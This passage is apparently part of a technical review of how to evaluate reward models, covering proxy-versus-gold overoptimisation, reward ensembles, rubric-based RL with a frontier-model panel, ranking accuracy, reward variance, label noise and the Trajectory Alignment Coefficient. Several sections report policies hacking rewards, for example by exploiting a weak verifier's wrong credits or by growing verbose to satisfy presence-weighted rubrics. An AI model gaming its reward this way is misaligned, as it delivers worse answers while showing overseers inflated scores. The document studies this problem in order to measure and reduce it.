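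Suppose four proxies score an answer 1 and the fifth mistakenly scores it 6, while all five score a second answer 1.8. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1.8, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.8 against 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also ranks the second answer higher, because the first answer's variance is 4, which lowers its score to 0, while the second has no variance and stays at 1.8.

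Human annotators' disagreement rate is often about 25%, so Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with 25% of the gold labels flipped. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over single proxies when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but using the mean score did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

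In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimisation, but to stop it the researchers also had to add a small penalty for moving away from the initial policy. With a single proxy, they needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles still helped when 35% of the labels were flipped.

The flips make the proxies' task more realistic by imitating people's random mistakes. Because they are random, the answer that the gold model scores higher is still more likely to win each comparison. People also make mistakes that depend on the answers, such as preferring one that sounds confident, and random flips don't reproduce these.

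The five proxies also started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in the initialisation of the final layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalise better if their members come from separate pretraining runs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the policy that is best for the members' average reward, so adding members does not remove a bias they all share.

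If the gold model has the same bias, the experiment will not register it as overoptimisation at all.

### What a gold score can't detect

An evaluator can measure the gap between proxy and gold scores very precisely, because the gold model can score any number of answers. The design therefore works well for comparing optimisation methods, proxy sizes and amounts of data against one fixed standard, but it can't show whether the policy improved by human standards. The proxy's training data come from the reference, as the simulated labels do in control tasks.

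Suppose the gold model overrates long answers by 0.3 for every extra 100 words, and the proxy has learned this bias from the labels. A policy trained on the proxy then writes answers that are 400 words longer, and their true reward is 0.2 lower. The gold score rises by 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so the experiment records a large improvement. A proxy that copied the gold model exactly would never show any overoptimisation.

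Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their design captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that their results might not transfer to real training because reward models' errors are correlated. All their reward models, including the gold one, started from pretrained GPT-3 models. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a reward based on AI judgements inherits the judging model's blind spots.

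An example in Gao and colleagues' appendix shows a gold model scoring a wrong answer above the right one. The prompt is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. From 30,000 answers, it picked a much stranger one that describes a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" and has a gold score of 0.55. A single question is little evidence about averages, but people would probably have caught this error.

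Neither Gao and colleagues nor Coste and colleagues report how often their gold model agrees with people. Coste and colleagues give win rates for the ensembles, mostly around 57% to 63% for the medium-sized proxies, but these aren't independent evidence because they calculated them by comparing gold scores.

They also printed sample answers. Policies trained on single proxies wrote long, repetitive ones, and the researchers judged the answers from the more cautious ensembles to be strong. But in response to a prompt about the closest airport to Seattle, four answers from those ensembles put Seattle-Tacoma airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, so at least three of them are wrong.

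Other researchers have compared the gold design only with other models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments instead of a gold score, and finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't depend on one particular kind of judge, but GPT-4 may share some of the policies' faults too.

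*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) uses a gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on readers' votes on stories posted to Reddit. The gold model and the proxies are all Qwen3 models. The researchers are unusually direct in describing their result as optimisation toward a learned reference, and they warn that part of the measured advantage may come from assumptions that the gold model and the proxies share. They tried a limited audit with another judge, but it was also a Qwen3 model and the results were inconclusive. They suggest comparing the gold model with its version before fine-tuning, on both human stories and the policies' stories, but note that even agreement between the two wouldn't establish how good people would find the stories.

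### A panel of three frontier models

Another approach is to grade policies with several strong models from different developers, none of which supplied the training reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. During training, one model, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

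Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers on the same rubrics. The researchers used the panel's unanimous verdicts as the reference and described it as "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

Every 25 training steps, a three-member panel reviewed the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. A credit counted as exploitation if all three members rejected it.

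| Training verifier | Subject | Share of new credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation on medical questions. The medical policy's score on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The HealthBench scores are useful support because they come from different prompts and criteria, although a fourth model, GPT-4.1, did the grading.

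The researchers had GPT-5.4 and a smaller model sort more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% the verifier credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted something related but too vague or different. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that the mistakes are typical of models that grade with rubrics, so the panel may sometimes make them too.

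A better verifier also can't fix a bad rubric. When judging with the rubric, the three panel models preferred the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the original policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

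The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. Whatever the reason, three frontier models using an incomplete rubric approved a policy that they judged worse overall.

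### What agreement with human graders leaves open

Unlike most gold-model studies, this one compared its reference with human experts. Medical and scientific experts had made about 3,200 judgments in each subject on whether answers met particular criteria. The comparison uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". An F1 score falls with both false alarms and misses. If both verdicts are equally common and the errors are symmetrical, a macro-F1 of 80 means that a model and the experts agree on 80% of criteria.

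| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong verifier | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel members' scores for agreement with the experts, from 79.4 to 81.3, are about as high as the agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. They are also clearly above the weak verifier's scores, which supports the finding that training with the weak verifier went wrong. But the strong verifier agrees with the experts about as well as the panel does, so these figures don't show which is right about the 15% to 28% of the strong verifier's new credits that the panel rejects.

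Requiring all three models to agree didn't raise agreement with the experts, so the models probably disagree with the experts on many of the same criteria. Two judges that each disagreed with the experts on a random 20% of criteria would agree with each other only 68% of the time. In a separate test on different answers, each of the three models agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The models may share mistakes, or the experts may have made mistakes that all three models avoided. Finding out which would require a second expert's verdict on the same criteria.

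Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses model judges to check product data for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. These correlations imply that its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still did better than any single judge, and adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. At a correlation of 0.34, three judges from different families would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

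Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because the rates exclude mistakes on which the panel was divided. That would be true if every unanimous rejection were correct. The rates could also be too high if the panel sometimes unanimously rejects a criterion that an expert would credit.

The experts also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, models that were not optimised against these verifiers. After training, a policy's answers contain many more of the borderline cases that a verifier tends to credit wrongly, and the panel may be less accurate on those cases than on ordinary answers. Experts could check this by grading a few hundred newly credited criteria in the trained policies' answers, including some that the panel accepted.

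## Language models: agreement with preference labels and what it predicts

Evaluators rarely compare a reward model for language with another reward function. People find it hard to put a number on an answer, but they can say which of two answers they prefer. Evaluators therefore collect such choices and count how often the reward model agrees with them. The result is the *ranking accuracy*:

accuracy = pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher / all labelled pairs

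Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy. Some benchmarks use one good answer and three bad ones, and count a success only if the good one scores highest, so guessing gives 25%. This test is harder, because a model that got each of the three comparisons right 90% of the time, independently, would succeed on only 73% of prompts.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores for each prompt, so an evaluator can skip the step in EPIC that removes differences in scale. But accuracy also doesn't reflect how bad a mistake is or which answers it involves.

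### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and a language model writes five answers.

| Answer | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Correct but brief | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Half right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Off topic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Would ruin the carpet | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Both reward models order six of the ten pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 60%. If we keep each model's highest-scoring answer, Model 2 gives us the best answer, while Model 1 gives us one that would ruin the carpet.

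Accuracy would be more informative if reward models made only random errors. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, considered a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, so that only part of any gain in the score is true reward. They computed this part numerically, but their equations simplify to

share of the gain that is real = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

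At 60% accuracy, about a tenth of the gain is real. At 75% it is half, and at 90% about nine tenths.

Their experimental results didn't follow this curve closely. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies. For each proxy, they compared the improvement in gold reward from a policy optimised for that proxy with the improvement from a policy optimised for the gold model itself.

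The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n selection grew stronger, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, independent noise can't explain such a fall, so some of the proxies' errors must have been systematic.

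### What benchmark scores have predicted

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's agreement with preference labels predicts how people judge a language model trained with it. They used nine reward models to label training data for copies of the same Llama model, then trained each copy with DPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

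Accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes predicted these votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with the outcome. The researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, but four of the nine trained models were rated slightly below the model they started from.

With only nine reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The predictor and the outcome also come from users of the same website, so they may partly reflect tastes that other people don't share. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area.

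Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. They scored 113 reward models on it, then had each one choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87. The high correlation isn't very surprising, since the benchmark's task of picking the best of four answers is nearly the same as picking the best of 16, and the reward models varied widely in quality.

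Benchmark scores tracked policy quality less consistently in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. The exceptions were reward models built on a different starting model from the policy's, or trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Some of these had top benchmark scores but produced clearly worse policies. The researchers therefore advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

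Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, doesn't seem to be a good substitute. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found an imperfect correlation between calibration and RewardBench 2 scores. Wen and colleagues found almost no correlation between calibration error and how well the policies performed.

### A correct order with hardly any signal

A reward model can order every answer correctly and still be slow to train with. In the next table, both reward models have an accuracy of 100% and use the same range of scores. Policy A writes the top three answers equally often and almost never writes the poor one. Policy B writes the fair answer half the time and the poor answer the other half.

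| | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 1 | 1 |
| Good answer | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Fair answer | 0 | 0.98 |
| Poor answer | −1 | −1 |
| **Variance for policy A** | 0.17 | 0.00007 |
| **Variance for policy B** | 0.25 | 0.98 |

The last two rows show the *reward variance*, which is how widely the scores spread over the answers that a given policy writes. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that answer more likely. Training raises the logit at a rate of

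probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

For policy A, the excellent answer's logit starts rising at a rate of ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.17 under Model 3 and ⅓ × 0.01 = 0.003 under Model 4, which is 50 times slower. Model 4 is better for policy B, where it raises the fair answer's logit about twice as fast as Model 3 does because it separates fair from poor more widely.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this. The time training needs to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −⅓, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

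They also proved, for simple policies like the one above, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost entirely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one good answer far above everything else. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

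Low variance is partly due to the scale of the scores. Multiplying Model 4's scores by 50 would restore the signal for policy A on this prompt, but no rescaling can correct a wrong order. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

In their main experiment, a gold reward model supplied the labels and graded the policies. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers generated by the initial policy (*on-policy*) and answers from an existing dataset (*off-policy*). They made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order.

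| Share of prompts with on-policy answers | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. There were only six reward models, and one was designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy usually hurts.

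For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned rewards raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned rewards than under the gold model, and could start to fall. Reward variance mostly affects how fast a policy improves at first, while accuracy matters more for how much it can eventually improve.

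Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several policies, and the best reward model depended on the policy. One had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the gold score equally well.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Many recent reward models are *generative*, meaning that a language model writes out its reasoning before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracies were 74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark, 87.9% and 88.5% on another, and 65.2% and 65.1% on a third.

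The researchers then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The training reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues think the judges' reasoning explains the difference. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. A judge correctly picks the more sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. They call a correct choice made for the wrong reason *spurious correctness*. It made up 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices, depending on the benchmark, and 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

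They also define a *fidelity score*, the share of all pairs in which the choice and the reasoning are both right. Across the judges they tested in training, this score correlated with the policies' results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

Most of that gap comes from the run that collapsed. For the other six judges, the published figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still does better, and evaluators want to predict collapses, but one collapsed run is weak evidence that accuracy predicts almost nothing.

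The fidelity score is also partly circular, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasoning and decided whether each judge's reasoning matched it. When the researchers scored Gemini 3 Pro itself, it had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, between 1.6% and 5.6%. They checked its verdicts against human annotators, but they acknowledge that the same choice can have several valid reasons.

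### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that the effect of an error depends on the policy and how it trains. They analysed simple policies that learn by following the exact gradient, and sorted errors by their effect on the true reward.

| Error in the learned reward | Effect on training |
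|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn the bad answer |
| A bad answer that the policy writes more often than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall on it |
| A wrong score is below the policy's average reward | Usually harmless, unless the answer is really the best one |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless if training is short enough |
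| A mediocre answer that the policy writes more often than the best one gets a low score | Can help |

The proof behind the fourth row covers only a fixed amount of training, and it requires the answer's initial probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. It therefore does not contradict the overrated cooker and the Mirage reward, where an error in a rarely visited place ruined the policy.

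To see how an error can help, take the true rewards from one of their simulations: 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else. Suppose the policy writes the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 35% of the time, and each of 60 bad answers 1% of the time. Its average reward is −0.27. By the formula for logits, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.27 ≈ 0.06 and the mediocre one's at 0.35 × 1.07 ≈ 0.37. Because the mediocre answer's logit rises so much faster, the best answer's probability at first falls. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the logits barely change.

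Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average becomes −0.9, so the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.095 while the mediocre answer's logit falls. The policy moves directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough initially.

This is a problem for any score that penalises every deviation. On the policy's own answers, the Pearson distance between the helpful reward and the true one is 0.58, not far below the 0.71 of an unrelated reward. A reward that swaps the scores of the best and mediocre answers has a distance of only 0.05 and correctly orders 120 of the 121 pairs with different true rewards, while the helpful reward correctly orders 61. Yet a policy trained for long enough on the swapped reward settles permanently on the mediocre answer.

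But the helpful reward helps only in some settings. It doesn't distinguish a mediocre answer from a bad one, so it works poorly for best-of-n sampling. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers from the same policy gives an average true reward of 0.60 when they are scored with the true reward and −0.09 with the helpful one. Even in reinforcement learning, the policy's true reward falls slightly at first, because the mediocre answer becomes less likely before the best one has become common. Someone who plans to use the reward with other policies or methods still needs a distance, because it describes errors in the reward itself.

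Shang and colleagues turned their categories into a *harm-aware accuracy*, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error when all the rejected answers score below the average of the policy's own answers. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the gold standard. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

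They also tested partial credit on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. When the policy met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could teach it only the easier one. In such cases, rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. Partial credit worked better in some other cases.

### How reliable the labels are

All these accuracies depend on labels that are sometimes wrong. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a reward model with a true accuracy of a will have a measured accuracy of

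a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a quarter of the preference labels are wrong, two reward models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% have measured accuracies of 70% and 65%. Their order stays the same, but the gap halves, so the evaluator needs more labels to be sure which model is better. With 1,000 labelled pairs, the margin of error on each measured accuracy is about three percentage points.

Real labelling errors aren't spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated noise in public preference datasets and found it common in both human and model labels. It also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. Errors of this kind can change which of two reward models scores higher if one of them shares the errors, as can happen when reward models are scored by distance from a reference.

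*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test set of HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences. Its method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of those to be mislabeled. A reward model that scores the better answer higher is marked wrong on every mislabeled pair. When two other models reviewed the same pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them, mainly because some were stricter than others about calling a label wrong. The figure of 191 therefore depends a good deal on which model did the checking.

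People may disagree about an answer because they want different things from it, not because one of them is mistaken. In the 2024 Arena data, the best judge, a group of language models, agreed with only 68.6% of the votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a newer benchmark that tests whether a reward model follows a particular user's criteria when the answers are about equally good overall.

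Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer can help separate clear cases from close ones. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether these strength ratings predict whether another annotator will agree. The results suggest that the ratings contain useful information, but they do not suggest that a step from 1 to 2 means as much as a step from 2 to 3.

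Labels written by models take less effort to collect but make the evaluation circular again. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of long research reports, takes its preferred answers from scores assigned by language models. The paper acknowledges this concern but replies that people verified all the labels and that only one of the 19 models evaluated had helped to produce any. The benchmark also excludes pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100, which makes the test harder but keeps the pairs with the least certain labels. Three annotators with PhDs who ranked the reports agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion.

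*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had three other models relabel all 2,400 answers to check its model-written labels. Of the resulting preferences, 91.7% kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. The benchmark therefore depends little on which model wrote the labels, but all four models can make the same mistake about the law, which only a lawyer's check would reveal.

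### Answers unlike those the policy writes

Even perfect labels can mislead if the labelled answers differ from those the policy produces, just as a distance can miss errors outside its coverage distribution. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, a benchmark built from other models' answers would have ranked one of the five reward models first even though it was the worst at judging the policy's own answers. That model had been trained without on-policy answers. Such reward models tended to train poor policies and cause reward hacking.

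Wen and colleagues found less benefit from taking the test answers from the model they were about to optimise, which didn't consistently improve the predictions. The quality of the answers mattered more. For best-of-n sampling, the most useful test was to tell middling answers from poor ones, and for PPO it was to tell very good answers from middling ones. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further, so that most of its later answers are good. The initial policy may produce too few good answers.

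How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the prompts used to measure it. In the same study, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts they used for training.

Which judge produces the better policy can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared policies trained with a fine-tuned judge and with the same judge before fine-tuning. When the judges reasoned before answering, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge peaked at a rating of 803 from the gold model but fell to 501 by step 460, below the other policy's 542. Comparing the policies at their peaks could therefore favor a different judge than comparing them at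 the end of training. When the judges answered directly, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge stayed ahead throughout.

*PoEM* (2026) offers a possible shortcut for evaluators who can't train a policy on every candidate reward. It combines policies already trained on other rewards to predict the policy that a new reward would produce. In one test, the new reward was an 8-billion-parameter model, and the existing policies were trained on five smaller reward models from the same family. On 325 of 347 prompts, the prediction was closer to the policy actually trained on the new reward than a second training run was. The five smaller models explained 87% of the variation in the larger model's scores for answers to the same prompt, while nine reward models from other groups explained 55%. The shortcut therefore probably works best when the new reward resembles ones the evaluator has already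 trained on.

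## Scoring a reward when there is no reference reward

Ranking accuracy uses people's choices instead of a reference reward, and it works for robots as well as for language models. Several other methods also avoid a reference reward, but each still needs some standard, such as a person's ranking of trajectories or an expert's behaviour, and that standard can also be wrong.

### Predicting held-out choices

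Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe two predictive measures. For both, the evaluator sets aside some of a user's choices between trajectories, fits a reward to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the choices set aside. *Prediction accuracy* is the share of correct predictions. *Log-likelihood* is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on those choices, so a wrong prediction lowers the score more when it was assigned a higher probability.

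Wilde and Alonso-Mora call these measures indirect, and both measures depend on the validation set. In the original cup task, the learned reward that wrongly gives 20 for the floor would get perfect accuracy if the validation set contained only choices between the dishwasher and the desk.

Log-likelihood also depends on the reward's scale. Suppose the owner picks the dishwasher over the desk 90% of the time. The true reward predicts 98.9%, which gives an average loss of 0.46 per choice. Halving every reward changes the prediction to 90.5% and lowers the loss to 0.33, but doesn't change the robot's behavior. An evaluator can avoid this by fitting each reward's scale on a separate set of choices before comparing log-likelihoods.

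Whether people compare whole trajectories or fragments also matters. Someone who sees only a fragment may judge it partly by what seems likely to happen next, which the rewards within the fragment don't include. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method for repairing rewards with simulated preferences over whole trajectories, partly to avoid relying on a wrong model of how people judge fragments. With whole trajectories, a learner can't easily tell which step made one better than another, but an evaluator doesn't need to know that, so they are probably the better choice for a held-out set.

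### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking that a reward implies. The person may rank only some of the pairs, and may call two trajectories equally good. The evaluator computes each trajectory's return under the candidate reward and applies Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

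TAC = (S − O) / √((S + O + T₁)(S + O + T₂))

S is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and O is the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and T₂ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, it is 1 less than twice the ranking accuracy.

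Suppose the owner ranks the dishwasher first and the desk second, and considers the floor and the bin equally bad.

| Reward for dishwasher, desk, floor, bin | S | O | T₁ | T₂ | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2, 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Undefined |

Failing to distinguish the dishwasher from the desk lowers the score less than reversing them. The last reward has no score because the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

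People can also rank gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a driving reward gives a total of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It ranks these three outcomes correctly, so its TAC is 1. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. Adding this gamble to the ranking puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order and lowers the TAC to 0.67. Ranking only the three sure outcomes would not have shown that the penalty for crashing is too small.

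TAC ignores potential shaping only if the two trajectories in each pair start in the same state or, for gambles, from the same distribution over states. Otherwise shaping can change the score, as it can with episode return correlation. In the shaped cup reward from the first section, starting in the study and leaving the cup on the desk has a true return of 5 and a shaped return of −15. Starting in the hall and using the floor has a true return of 1 and a shaped return of −1. The shaped reward reverses the order of the two trajectories, so TAC would penalise it for a harmless change.

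TAC also depends on which trajectories people rank. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, for example from partly trained agents. In Hungry-Thirsty, the small grid with food and water, they ordered 54 rewards by TAC on random subsets of trajectories and compared each ordering with the one from 1,200 trajectories. The average Kendall correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Twelve trajectories are enough to find bad rewards, but probably too few to rank similar ones.

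### Does the coefficient help people choose a reward?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of Hungry-Thirsty rewards. Participants could always see a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly by an expert. In one condition they also saw each reward's TAC, and in another they saw both the TAC and a chart comparing the rankings.

Participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without TAC, 93% with TAC, and 95% with both TAC and the chart. The paper's abstract gives the relative improvement as 41%, slightly less than these averages imply, and reports that 82% of participants preferred having TAC. The average time taken to choose fell by about half, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the measurement does not include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

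The researchers ranked the trajectories by the task's own score, the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, instead of having a human expert rank them. They then judged the trained agents by the same score. The study therefore shows that practitioners make better choices when someone summarises a correct ranking for them, but it doesn't test whether an expert's ranking would be correct.

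In 11 of the 12 pairs, participants were also choosing between a usable reward and one that barely worked. Agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while those trained on the better one averaged about 30 to 52. More than half of the participants still did no better than chance without TAC, so judging a reward from its four numbers is hard.

### Turning the coefficient into a training objective

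Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested TAC on a harder task, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. This time the comparisons came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of videos. Participants saw 15 of those pairs, along with both trajectories' returns under their own current weights. Six participants also saw the TAC.

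Agents trained on the final rewards from the group with TAC landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without it. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The five people without TAC had a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20, which would result if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. Participants with TAC still changed their weights about 44 times, compared with about 50 times for those without it.

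The researchers then trained rewards to maximise TAC directly. TAC changes in jumps when two trajectories swap places, so gradient methods can't optimise it. Their substitute, Soft-TAC, gives each comparison a smooth score:

tanh(k × (return of preferred trajectory − return of the other))

The score is close to 1 if the reward clearly ranks the pair correctly and close to −1 if the ranking is clearly wrong. As k grows, the average over all pairs approaches TAC.

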